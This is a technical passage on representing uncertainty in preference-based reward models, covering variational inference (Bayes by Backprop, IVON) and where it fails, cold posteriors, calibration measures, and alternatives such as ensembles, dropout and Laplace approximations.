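A Gaussian prior is convenient but can perform badly. Blundell and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 1,200 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Bayes by Backprop had a test error of 2.04% with a Gaussian prior, worse than the 1.88% of plain gradient descent. With a prior that mixed a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, the error fell to 1.32%, close to the 1.36% of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

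"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" chose the prior's widths using held-out data. Learning them by gradient descent along with the other parameters gave worse results, because the prior has few parameters and quickly adapted to the poor initial weights, then kept the network near them. For a reward model, the widths can be chosen using held-out comparisons, together with a check of the preferences that the prior implies. If comparisons arrive in rounds, the weight distribution q fitted in one round can also serve as the prior for the next.

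The initial scales determine how much noise the network faces early in training. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1, a scale of 0.1 on every weight gives the sum noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, which may obscure the signal, while a scale of 0.001 gives 0.03. Starting small makes early training resemble that of an ordinary network, but the scales then have to grow wherever the data leave a weight undetermined. Stopping too early can leave them near their starting values, and the model will then appear more certain than the data justify.

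Blundell and colleagues tried averaging the gradient over 1, 2, 5 or 10 samples of the weights per step. Each sample requires another forward and backward pass. Many implementations use one sample in training and more for prediction, because a developer needs several sampled reward functions to see any spread.

The extra memory use is harder to reduce. The method trains two numbers per weight instead of one, and Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two running averages for each number it trains. A variational network therefore needs six stored numbers per weight, twice as many as an ordinary network.

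### Weighting the KL term

The KL term should be counted once per pass through the dataset. If the loss is summed over each of M minibatches, the simplest choice is to add KL/M to each minibatch's loss. Many programs average the loss over a minibatch instead, and then the term to add is KL/n, where n is the number of comparisons in the dataset. Forgetting to divide by n is an easy mistake. With 10,000 comparisons, it gives the KL term 10,000 times its proper weight, so the whole dataset has only the influence that a single comparison should have, and q stays close to the prior.

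Blundell and colleagues also tried unequal shares, in which each minibatch gets half the KL weight of the one before it. With ten minibatches, the first gets 50% of the KL term and the last gets 0.1%. The updates in each pass therefore depend mainly on the prior at first and mainly on the data later. The shares still sum to one, so the objective is the same on average.

Multiplying the entire KL term by a factor β below 1 is a different matter. The objective becomes

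Σ E_q[ log σ( r_w(a_i) − r_w(b_i) ) ] − β KL( q ‖ p ),

and its ideal solution is no longer the posterior. It is the distribution proportional to p(w) p(D | w)^(1/β), which is what Bayes' rule would give if every answer had been recorded 1/β times. In the one-weight example with β = 0.1, the single answer counts as ten identical ones. The target's mean moves from 0.41 to 1.71 and its standard deviation from 0.91 to 0.66. The probability that people favour the larger feature rises from 67% to 99.8%, although only one person has answered.

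Such a model may still predict held-out answers well, and the KL weight β can be tuned for that. But choosing which comparisons to ask for next depends on the width of the distribution, which is partly determined by the hand-chosen β. Reward uncertainties from two variational models are therefore hard to compare unless both papers report their KL weight.

### From description length to large networks

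Blundell and colleagues trace this approach to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Graves in 2011, who derived the same objective from data compression. One can transmit a dataset by sending a network's weights and then its prediction errors. The KL term measures the message length needed for the weights, and the expected loss measures the length needed for the errors. Graves fitted independent Gaussians with approximate gradients. Bayes by Backprop made the gradients unbiased and allowed non-Gaussian priors.

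The fitted scales do carry information. When Blundell and colleagues zeroed the 95% of weights with the smallest mean-to-scale ratios, the digit network's error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%. In a curve-fitting example, their network's predictions spread out where there were no data, while an ordinary network produced a single arbitrary curve.

For years variational training did not scale to large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) lists the explanations researchers had offered, including noisy gradients, poor priors and problems with the weighting of the KL term. Shen and colleagues use an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) to argue against some theorists' doubts that variational training could ever give both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates.

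IVON still fits a mean-field Gaussian, but it does not train the scales by gradient descent. For each weight it keeps a running estimate h of the curvature of the average loss, and sets

s = 1 / √( λ (h + δ) ),

where δ is the weight decay, which stands in for the prior, and λ is normally the number of training examples. A weight on which the loss depends sharply gets a small scale. To estimate the curvature, IVON multiplies the slope at the sampled weight by (w − m)/s². If the slope tends to be positive when the noise has pushed the weight up and negative when it has pushed it down, the loss is bowl-shaped and the product is positive on average. In the one-weight example, λ and δ are both 1 and the average curvature at the best q is 0.21, so the formula gives s = 1/√1.21 = 0.91, the same value as before.

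IVON uses nearly as little compute and memory as Adam, because it stores three numbers per weight and needs one extra random draw per step. The factor λ also controls the KL weight, so setting it above the number of examples has the same effect as setting β below 1. The starting value of h fixes the initial scales. Shen and colleagues recommend values from 0.01 to 1, which for 10,000 comparisons and negligible weight decay give initial scales from 0.1 down to 0.01. Smaller values of h can destabilise training, and larger ones may hurt performance.

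The results are good for a method that many had dismissed. Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a 773-million-weight GPT-2 language model from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. On ImageNet, IVON classified 77.5% of images correctly, against 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for plain stochastic gradient descent. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.022, against 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for stochastic gradient descent.

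A smaller test on the image set CIFAR-10 allows a direct comparison with the older algorithm, which is hard to run on larger problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 91.9% | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.053 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 93.6% | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.029 |

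Bayes by Backprop was worse than ordinary training on both measures here. A single IVON run was better calibrated than the ensemble but less accurate, and its training took roughly a fifth of the computation. IVON's developers ran these comparisons themselves. More independent evidence comes from a 2021 competition that scored methods on how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior requiring far more computation. An earlier version of IVON, also combining several runs, won both tracks. IVON's known weaknesses are poor results with batch normalisation, a common type of layer in image networks, and the computation needed to draw extra samples.

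Later work moved to larger language models by restricting q to a small set of added weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a pretrained model and trains only small matrices attached to its layers. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, replaced AdamW with IVON to train these matrices for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. They report a 2.8% gain in accuracy and a 4.6% improvement in calibration error. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) applies the method to Llama-3.2-3B and notes that lowering λ after training makes the sampled models more diverse. This helps generate varied text, but it also means that the spread of q can be adjusted at will after training.

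*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) uses IVON on models that answer questions about images. It also describes predicting with less compute by ignoring the scales and running the model once with the mean weights. For a reward model, this would give a usable score but no uncertainty estimate. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON for reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answers. There, q is the distribution over the policy's weights, and its noise makes the policy's answers more varied.

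### Has anyone trained a reward model this way?

LoRA weights, IVON and the Bradley-Terry loss are all available and could be combined to build a variational reward model on top of a language model. A literature search found no published reward model that combines them, though one may well exist. *RewardUQ* surveys ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation (a Gaussian fitted around a trained network's weights) and networks that output a variance, but no method that uses a variational distribution over the weights. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) cite the IVON paper as a sign that Bayesian deep learning now scales better, but their experiments compare their own method, a type of Kalman filter, with an ensemble, dropout, Laplace and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer.

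The closest match is still the grid-world model of Chen and colleagues, who cite Bayes by Backprop. Their paper specifies the Adam optimiser, minibatches of 32 and a cross-entropy loss, but doesn't mention an ELBO, a KL weight, the width of the prior or the initial scales. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective would keep the scales from shrinking towards zero, so a reader cannot tell how much of the spread in the sampled rewards comes from the data and how much from the initial scales.

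Blundell and colleagues trained an even earlier network to predict rewards, using numerical rewards rather than comparisons. The task was to choose which mushrooms to eat, where eating an edible one earned 5 and eating a poisonous one could lose 35. An agent that drew weights from q and acted on their predictions tried both eating and leaving mushrooms from the start, and soon chose almost perfectly. An agent with fixed weights that always took the option with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps.

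Several recent reward models have "variational" or "Bayesian" in their descriptions but place the distribution somewhere else:

- *VRM* (2026) maximises an ELBO over hidden features of an answer and over the importance of objectives such as safety for a given prompt.
- *MAVRL* (2026) fits a distribution over reward functions to several types of feedback, using the type of variational inference in which an encoder network maps data directly to the distribution.
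- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) approximates a distribution over the preference probability itself, given a few example comparisons in the prompt.

In the first and third of these, the uncertain quantity belongs to a particular prompt or pair, and the distribution does not directly express uncertainty about the network's weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer, because it treats the final layer's weights as random to capture epistemic uncertainty. The earlier layers, which determine what features of an answer the reward can depend on, have fixed weights.

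## Where the variational approximation goes wrong

The uncertainty of a variational reward model can be wrong for three reasons. The family of distributions chosen for q may contain nothing close to the posterior, the prior may favour implausible reward functions, or people may not answer comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A more flexible q helps only with the first problem. More data reduces the influence of the prior, but if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, more data also makes the posterior narrower around the wrong reward.

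### Two correlated weights

Suppose the reward is again a × facts + b × length, but in every comparison one summary has an extra fact and the other is 100 words longer. The answers then depend only on a − b. If a and b have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1.9, both a − b and a + b start with variance 3.8. About 19 answers, split nearly evenly, reduce the variance of a − b to 0.2 and leave that of a + b unchanged. The posterior is then roughly Gaussian, with variance 1 for each of a and b and a correlation of 0.9 between them.

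A mean-field q cannot represent the correlation, so it has to compromise. For a Gaussian posterior, the part of KL( q ‖ posterior ) that depends on the scale s_j is

½ ( Λ_jj s_j² − log s_j² ),

where Λ is the inverse of the posterior's covariance matrix. The minimum is at s_j² = 1/Λ_jj, which here equals 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This is the variance that one weight would have if the other were known exactly. The means are correct, but the variances of the reward differences are not:

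| New pair | Reward difference | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra fact against 100 extra words | a − b | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| One summary has both the extra fact and the extra words | a + b | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The mean-field approximation overstates the uncertainty about the kind of pair it was trained on and greatly understates it for the other kind. If the mean of a + b is 1, the exact posterior gives a 70% probability that people prefer the summary with both advantages, while mean-field gives 95%. Mean-field also assigns both kinds of pair the same variance, so a program that uses variance to choose the next comparison won't favour the kind that people have never judged.

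Comparison data tend to produce such correlations because each answer constrains only one combination of the weights, determined by the difference between the two items' features. Comparisons also don't fix the zero of the reward scale, which adds more correlation. If every item had its own weight, for example, comparisons would determine the differences between weights but not their common level, so all the weights would be positively correlated.

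Mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty about the weights, but it can overestimate uncertainty about some predictions, contrary to how researchers usually describe it. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* for linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight. The mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one on average over the training inputs, but no larger on average over inputs spread equally in all directions.

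The overestimate can grow with the number of weights. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data reduce the variance to 0.01 along one direction that involves all the weights equally. With two weights, the mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02. With 1,000 weights it is 0.91, so the model has learned almost nothing, even though the data determine the prediction well. Odgers and colleagues show the same effect with 1,024 weights, where the mean-field prediction is nearly indistinguishable from the prior.

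Their proofs cover linear regression, not networks or comparisons. As preliminary evidence for networks, they used IVON, the optimiser described in the previous section, to fit two-hidden-layer networks to a sine curve. A network with 512 units per layer had much wider intervals around the data than one with 16. A reward model with millions of random weights, trained on a few thousand comparisons, could plausibly have the same problem.

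### Too little uncertainty between clusters

The overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs has been studied for longer. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) considers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Suppose two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and a third input lies on the same line, closer to the origin than either. Under any mean-field Gaussian, whatever the prior or optimiser, the output variance at the third input is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data, it can therefore be at most 0.14 at such points between them, however far apart the clusters are.

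The exact posterior has no such limit. Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points and compared mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. They also compared it with the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed closely and were much less certain between the clusters than near the data, whereas mean-field inference was equally confident in both places.

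Foong and colleagues also prove that with two hidden layers, a mean-field Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and variance function, but training does not necessarily find such a solution. In their tests, deeper networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, the same pattern as in the two-weight example. When they started training from a solution with the right uncertainty, maximising the ELBO moved the network away from that solution.

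*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more favourable results for deeper networks. In its experiment with 100 units per layer, a one-layer network had little uncertainty between clusters, while a three-layer network had considerable uncertainty there, although still less than HMC. The experiment included choosing the temperature, which sets the balance between prior and data, so its results do not contradict the failures that Foong and colleagues found without such tuning.

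These errors can make active learning worse than random selection. Foong and colleagues started with five random points from a ship-engine dataset of 11,934, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the point with the largest predicted variance. The table gives the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

| Method | Most uncertain points | Random points |
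|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one-layer limit | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The one-layer mean-field network kept choosing points on the outside of the dataset and left out whole clusters near the centre. With four layers, choosing by uncertainty neither helped nor hurt. This was regression on numerical labels, so the figures do not carry over to comparisons. Still, the Gaussian process results suggest that the problem was the approximation rather than the idea of asking about uncertain points.

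### Hidden units that revert to the prior

Maximising the ELBO can also switch off parts of a network. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units to predict house prices. In 39 of the units, the approximate posterior for the output weight was concentrated near zero, and those for all the incoming weights had returned to the prior.

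The KL term explains this pruning. Once a unit's output weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the predictions, so they can return to the prior, where their KL is zero, without worsening the fit. With an N(0, 1) prior, fixing one output weight at zero with a scale of 0.01 adds 4.1 units of KL. The 13 incoming weights then add none, and the unit adds almost no noise to the output. This approximates the posterior badly when the dataset is small, because the output weights should then be uncertain instead of confidently zero. In simulations, pruning happened even when the data came from a network of the same form and training started at the true weights, though it became less severe with more data.

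The network of Blundell and colleagues, described in the previous section, kept nearly all its accuracy after they removed 95% of its weights. Trippe and Turner think this kind of compressibility may be a symptom of overpruning and therefore a flaw. In an overpruned reward network, every sampled reward function would ignore the pruned features, so agreement among the samples would be weak evidence of what people want. Trippe and Turner also found that a more flexible q, a Gaussian with full correlations within each layer, predicted worse than mean-field on five of six small datasets, though it lacked the noise reduction of local reparameterisation.

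In very wide networks, the predictions can revert completely to the prior. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves this for networks of any depth whose activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), as with tanh. For a fixed dataset, the mean and variance of the best mean-field Gaussian's predictions converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The proof covers both Gaussian noise and the logistic likelihood.

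A similar argument works for comparisons. The best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. If reward differences have variance 1 under the prior, each comparison contributes −0.806 to the prior's ELBO, as in the earlier table. The log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so with 1,000 comparisons the KL term of the best q is at most 806, whatever the network's width. This limit applies to all the weights together, so the wider the network, the less its predictions can move away from the prior's.

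The formal bounds are too loose to be useful at realistic widths, but experiments showed the effect at much smaller widths than the bounds require. With two data points at −1 and +1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width exceeded 1,000. Coker and colleagues also construct a dataset on which ReLU networks do not converge to the prior in this way. Their ReLU results on real data were mixed, but wider networks still tended to fit worse.

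IVON has trained GPT-2 successfully, which shows that large variational networks can learn, but that model had 50 billion tokens of training data. The theory that wide variational networks fail to learn from their data assumes that width grows much faster than the dataset. A reward model trained on few comparisons is closer to that condition than GPT-2 was.

### Cold posteriors

Some evidence suggests that even an accurate posterior can predict badly. A cold posterior is proportional to

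( p(D | w) p(w) )^(1/T), with T < 1,

and is narrower than the Bayesian posterior, which has T = 1. The KL weight β from the previous section sharpens only the likelihood, whereas the temperature T also sharpens the prior.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* reports tests that sampled the posterior with a Monte Carlo method, so the mean-field approximation could not have caused the results. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, averaging over the posterior at temperature T = 1 gave worse predictions than ordinary training. Temperatures below 0.1 gave better predictions, and the improvement persisted down to 0.0001. For a text classifier, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The researchers also found that published variational methods commonly weighted the KL term by factors between 0.00001 and 0.5. They knew of no published Bayesian neural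 network that performed well at T = 1.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) gave the main reply in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They ran HMC on 512 TPU chips, using the whole dataset for every gradient, and a single sample could require tens of thousands of passes through the data. Their networks closely resembled those of the earlier study, but they did not use data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images). At T = 1 the posterior predicted better than ordinary training and ensembles, and cooling was unnecessary. They concluded that the effect was largely an artifact of augmentation, which has no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

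Long HMC runs are the best reference available, but they are imperfect. Separate runs agreed well on most predictions but differed in some weights. Izmailov and colleagues also found that ensembles came closer to the HMC predictions than standard variational inference did, so deriving a variational method from Bayes' rule does not guarantee that it approximates Bayesian inference better than an ensemble does.

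The dispute over the cold posterior effect has continued. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 arguing that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it for all models. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, where Bayesian networks estimated the value of actions in simplified Atari games. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures, colder posteriors were clearly associated with higher scores.

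Odgers and colleagues add a cause specific to mean-field inference. Mean-field inference overestimates the variance on familiar inputs, so cooling can bring its predictions closer to the exact posterior's even if the prior and likelihood are correct. In the two-weight example, a temperature T multiplies both mean-field variances by T, but matching the exact variance of a − b requires T = 0.53, while matching that of a + b requires T = 10. Cooling to 0.53 therefore makes the variance of a + b, the unfamiliar pair, 19 times too small. In Odgers and colleagues' regression experiments, too, the best temperature was below 1 for familiar data and higher, often above 1, for shifted data.

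I would therefore not expect one temperature or KL weight to suit both uses of a reward model's uncertainty.

It is harder to tell whether the prior is at fault. Blundell and colleagues considerably improved their variational network by changing the prior's shape. Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC, found that Gaussian, mixture-of-Gaussians and logistic priors performed similarly, and that the prior's width mattered little. The two studies used different networks and tasks, but some of the apparent sensitivity to the prior may come from the variational approximation.

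Extreme priors still cause problems. Foong and colleagues note that when a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has independent N(0, 1) priors on its weights, its output has a standard deviation of about 1,000 under the prior. If reward differences had even 1% of that spread, their standard deviation would be 10, as in the earlier one-weight example, where the prior mostly implied near-unanimous preferences. Training data correct this for familiar pairs, but for other pairs the posterior's uncertainty comes mostly from the prior.

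### A narrow posterior around the wrong reward

With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions whose predicted answers are closest, in KL divergence, to the answers people give, even if none of them predicts those answers correctly.

Inconsistent answers mainly distort the scale. Suppose people answer a fifth of all comparisons by flipping a coin and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. An item that leads by 4 then wins 89% of the time instead of 98%, which looks like a lead of 2.05. A lead of 1 looks like 0.78. The items keep their order, but large differences shrink more than small ones, which matters when a policy must choose between a small chance of an excellent answer and a safe, mediocre one. Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers works if the rate it assumes is about right.

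Disagreement between people can do more harm. Suppose 60% of them care only about facts and 40% only about length, and each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 1.95 on the favoured feature. The data contain 5,000 comparisons in which one summary has both an extra fact and 100 extra words, and 5,000 in which one summary has the extra fact and the other has the extra words. People choose the summary with both advantages 87.5% of the time, and the extra fact over the extra words 57.5% of the time. A reward with weights a = 1.12 on the extra fact and b = 0.82 on the extra words reproduces both percentages, but it doesn't match any individual's preferences.

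When one summary has three extra facts and the other is 100 words longer, the model predicts that 93% of people prefer the summary with more facts, with a 95% credible interval of 92% to 94%. The true figure is 65%, because nearly everyone in the first group prefers that summary but only an eighth of the second group does.

Sometimes no reward function can fit people's preferences. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 88% of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a single score, and the best fit gives all three the same score. After 1,000 answers to each comparison, the posterior for the probability that people choose A over B is 50%, give or take 2.5 percentage points, although the true rate is 88%. An arbitrarily large network with an exact posterior would have the same error.

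Zhou and Biyik had this kind of problem with labels from a crowd of human annotators. None of their five methods predicted the held-out answers well. They attribute this to differences in the annotators' preferences and suggest methods that can represent a posterior with several peaks. Such methods would not be enough on their own, because in the example above the likelihood has a single peak at the compromise. The model of the answers has to change, for instance by giving each annotator or group its own reward function.

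### Calibration and what it can reveal

Predictions are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σ (share of comparisons in the bin) × | observed frequency − average prediction |.

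Suppose the model's average prediction is 70% on 600 comparisons, where people agree with it 65% of the time, and 90% on another 400, where they agree 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Small test sets inflate the ECE. In a bin of 100 comparisons with a true probability of 70%, chance alone produces an average gap of nearly 0.04.

Preference datasets often list the chosen answer first, so the observed frequency for "first answer preferred" would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by including each comparison a second time with the answers swapped and the label reversed.

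ECE can show that predictions are systematically too extreme or too close to 50% on data like the test set, but it is much less informative about epistemic uncertainty. In the two-weight example, if a + b has mean zero, the predicted preference is 50% whether the variance of a + b is 0.38 or 3.8, so the ECE is the same. A model that predicts 50% for everything has an ECE of zero on the swapped dataset. The facts-and-length model above would also have an almost perfect ECE on new comparisons of the two kinds it was trained on.

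The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the answer (0 or 1), at least penalises uninformative predictions. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score and ECE can rank methods differently. In a calibration test on one simulated walking task, Zhou and Biyik's Kalman filter had the lowest ECE, while an ensemble had the best Brier score. The test gives little basis for choosing between methods, because it had only three runs per method and didn't include a variational network.

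*RewardUQ* also checks calibration for bounds on the preference probability. The upper bound for A over B combines the highest plausible reward for A with the lowest for B, and the lower bound does the reverse. The error measures only how far the average bound in a bin falls on the wrong side of the observed frequency. This tests the reported uncertainty more directly, but bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass. Bounds built from separate reward intervals also include uncertainty about the offset that the two rewards share. For the earlier pair of items with correlation 0.98 and a mean difference of 0.5, intervals of two standard deviations around each reward imply a preference between 3% and 99%, while the same interval around the difference gives 52% to 71%. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the two reward intervals do not overlap, and overly wide intervals would lower this count.

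Testing on comparisons unlike those in training, such as answers from a later policy, new topics or different annotators, can expose failures that an ordinary held-out set misses. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically when the test points lay between clusters of training data. For a reward model, the most useful test set of this kind is probably a sample of answers from a policy trained against it, with new human judgements, because overconfidence about those answers does the most damage.

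A model can do well under one distribution shift and badly under another, and the bad result alone is not enough to determine the cause. Even the HMC posteriors of Izmailov and colleagues, which were good at detecting unfamiliar images, classified surprisingly badly when the type of data changed, and a more accurate approximation would not have helped there.

Finding the cause requires other checks. On a small reward network, one can run HMC with the same prior and likelihood. Any difference from the variational predictions is then due to q or its training. Repeating the same comparisons with several people measures how much they disagree. Asking people to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C tests the Bradley-Terry model directly, because the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C should add up to the log-odds of preferring A to C.

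## Other ways to represent uncertainty about a reward

Researchers use the words "Bayesian", "variational" and "uncertainty-aware" for reward models that work in quite different ways. The table compares the variational distribution over weights, described in the previous sections, with the main alternatives.

| Method | What is random | How developers fit it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational weights | The network's weights | Maximise the ELBO over q | Extra stored numbers for each weight; several passes per prediction |
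| Ensemble | Which of K networks gives the score | Train K networks separately | K times the training, storage and prediction |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The set of inactive units | Train one network with dropout | Several passes per prediction |
| Laplace approximation | Weights near the best setting | Train one network, then compute the curvature of the loss | A matrix whose size is the square of the number of weights |
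| Markov chain sampling | The network's weights | Accept or reject many small changes to the weights | Thousands of likelihood evaluations |
| Epistemic neural network | An extra input to the network | Train one network over many draws of that input | A small additional network |
| Variational rewards | The reward of each state and action | Maximise an ELBO with an encoder network | One pass per prediction |
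| Variational features | Hidden features of an answer | Maximise an ELBO with an encoder network | One pass per prediction |
| Mean-and-variance network | The reward, even with fixed weights | Maximise the likelihood of the answers | One extra output |

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of K reward models that start from different random weights and sometimes train on different resamples of the comparisons. The reward is the mean of their scores, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation. Each model minimises the ordinary loss, so how much the models disagree depends partly on their initial weights, and no explicit prior controls it.

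In the earlier facts-and-length example, the eight comparisons give information only about a + b, and gradient descent leaves a − b at its starting value. If each model's a and b start as draws from N(0, 1), the ensemble's spread for a − b matches the posterior standard deviation of 1.41. Starting values ten times smaller would make the spread ten times too small. Every model reaches a + b = 1.95, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about pairs like those in training, although the posterior for a + b still has a standard deviation of about 0.8. Resampling the comparisons for each model would restore some of the spread in a + b.

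*RewardUQ* penalises each ensemble member for moving away from its own starting weights. This preserves disagreement between members and works like a prior with a different random centre for each one. *RewardUQ* also adds the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues, described earlier, and notes that developers often overlook this step.

In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer keeps switching off random units when the trained network makes predictions, so each random pattern of inactive units, called a mask, gives a different reward. Training with dropout has an interpretation as variational inference, with a q under which groups of weights are either at their learned values or at zero. In the usual version, though, the developer sets the dropout rate p by hand. Take a final layer with weights v_j on features z_j, and use the same mask for both answers. The variance of the reward difference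 is then

p/(1 − p) × Σ v_j² ( z_j(A) − z_j(B) )².

This formula does not include the number of comparisons. If p = 0.1 and the sum equals 1, the standard deviation is 0.33 whether the layer was trained on a hundred comparisons or a million. More data can change the standard deviation only by changing the weights.

The dropout method in *RewardUQ* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of a separate reward network. DPO trains a language model on comparisons and treats the change in an answer's log-probability, relative to a reference model, as the answer's reward. This reward is also known only up to a constant for each prompt. Both answers in a training comparison share a dropout mask, so each mask defines one reward function, as a draw of the weights does in variational training.

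### Laplace, Markov chains and epistemic networks

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and places a Gaussian around its best weights. The covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the one-weight example, the best weight is 0.40 and the second derivative there is 1.24, so the standard deviation is 1/√1.24 = 0.90, close to the exact posterior's 0.91.

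Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give three reasons for not applying this method to a whole language model. Computing the Hessian takes a full pass over a dataset that grows with every round of questions. Storing it takes memory that grows with the square of the number of weights. The matrix may also be indefinite, meaning the loss curves downwards in some direction and no valid Gaussian exists. They therefore freeze the language model and compute the exact Hessian only for the final layer, or head, which has about 512 weights.

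For a linear head, the reward is r(x) = v·z(x), where z(x) is the list of features that the frozen model computes. The Hessian is

H = Σ σ′(d_i) ( z(a_i) − z(b_i) )( z(a_i) − z(b_i) )ᵀ + λI,

where d_i is the fitted reward difference in comparison i, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and λ is the precision (one over the variance) of the prior. The variance of a new reward difference is ( z(A) − z(B) )ᵀ H⁻¹ ( z(A) − z(B) ).

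The Laplace head in *RewardUQ* omits the factors σ′(d_i), because including them would require recomputing the whole sum after every weight update. Since σ′ is at most 1/4, omitting it makes each comparison count at least four times as much. This lowers the standard deviation from 0.90 to 0.71 in the one-weight example, and by at least half where the data outweigh the prior. The published formulas also use the average loss to find the best weights but the summed loss in the Hessian, with the same λ in both. If the code follows them, the prior is n times stronger when finding the weights than in the Hessian, where n is the number of comparisons.

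Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the last-layer method of Brown and Niekum described earlier, uses Markov chain sampling, which doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Because the method freezes the features, it can sum each clip's features once and then compute the clip's reward under any proposed weights with a single dot product. Older Bayesian methods that learned from demonstrations had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every proposal, which Brown and Niekum estimate would take more than ten hours per sample for an Atari game.

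The same method gives a policy's value under every sampled reward function. These values can be used to estimate the policy's performance cautiously, for example by taking the value it exceeds under 95% of the samples. One way to obtain the features is to first train the whole network on the comparisons.

An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different reward function. An ensemble is the special case in which the index selects a member. In a common design that takes little extra compute, a small network reads the main model's features and the index, then adds a correction to the reward. Training averages the loss over many draws of the index. Part of the small network often has fixed random weights, so that the corrections still vary with the index on unfamiliar answers, and the size of this part acts as a prior.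 Researchers have used such networks with language models mainly to choose queries.

### Why only part of a large model has random weights

A full covariance matrix for 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, compared with 262,144 for a head of 512 weights. An ensemble of eight separate 7-billion-weight models has 56 billion weights to train and store. The IVON run on GPT-2 showed that mean-field variational inference needs much less memory, so memory alone does not rule it out.

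To predict with twenty samples of the weights, any method with random weights throughout the network needs twenty passes through the language model for every answer. If only the head is random, the model computes the features once and applies twenty heads to them. In *RewardUQ*, each head in the ensemble has two layers of 128 units. With 2,560 features, that is about 345,000 weights per head, so 20 heads add less than 0.2% to the number of weights in a 4-billion-weight model.

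Choosing a prior is also easier for new weights. A Gaussian centred on zero makes little sense for pretrained weights, because their values already encode most of what the model has learned about language. It suits a new head, which has no pretrained values to preserve, and a LoRA adapter, where zero weights leave the pretrained model unchanged.

A linear head also makes inference simpler. With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, the log-posterior is concave, so it has a single peak and none of the symmetries that complicate a deep network's posterior. A full-covariance Gaussian over 512 weights has 512 means and 131,328 variances and covariances, which is few enough to fit variationally without the mean-field approximation and its errors.

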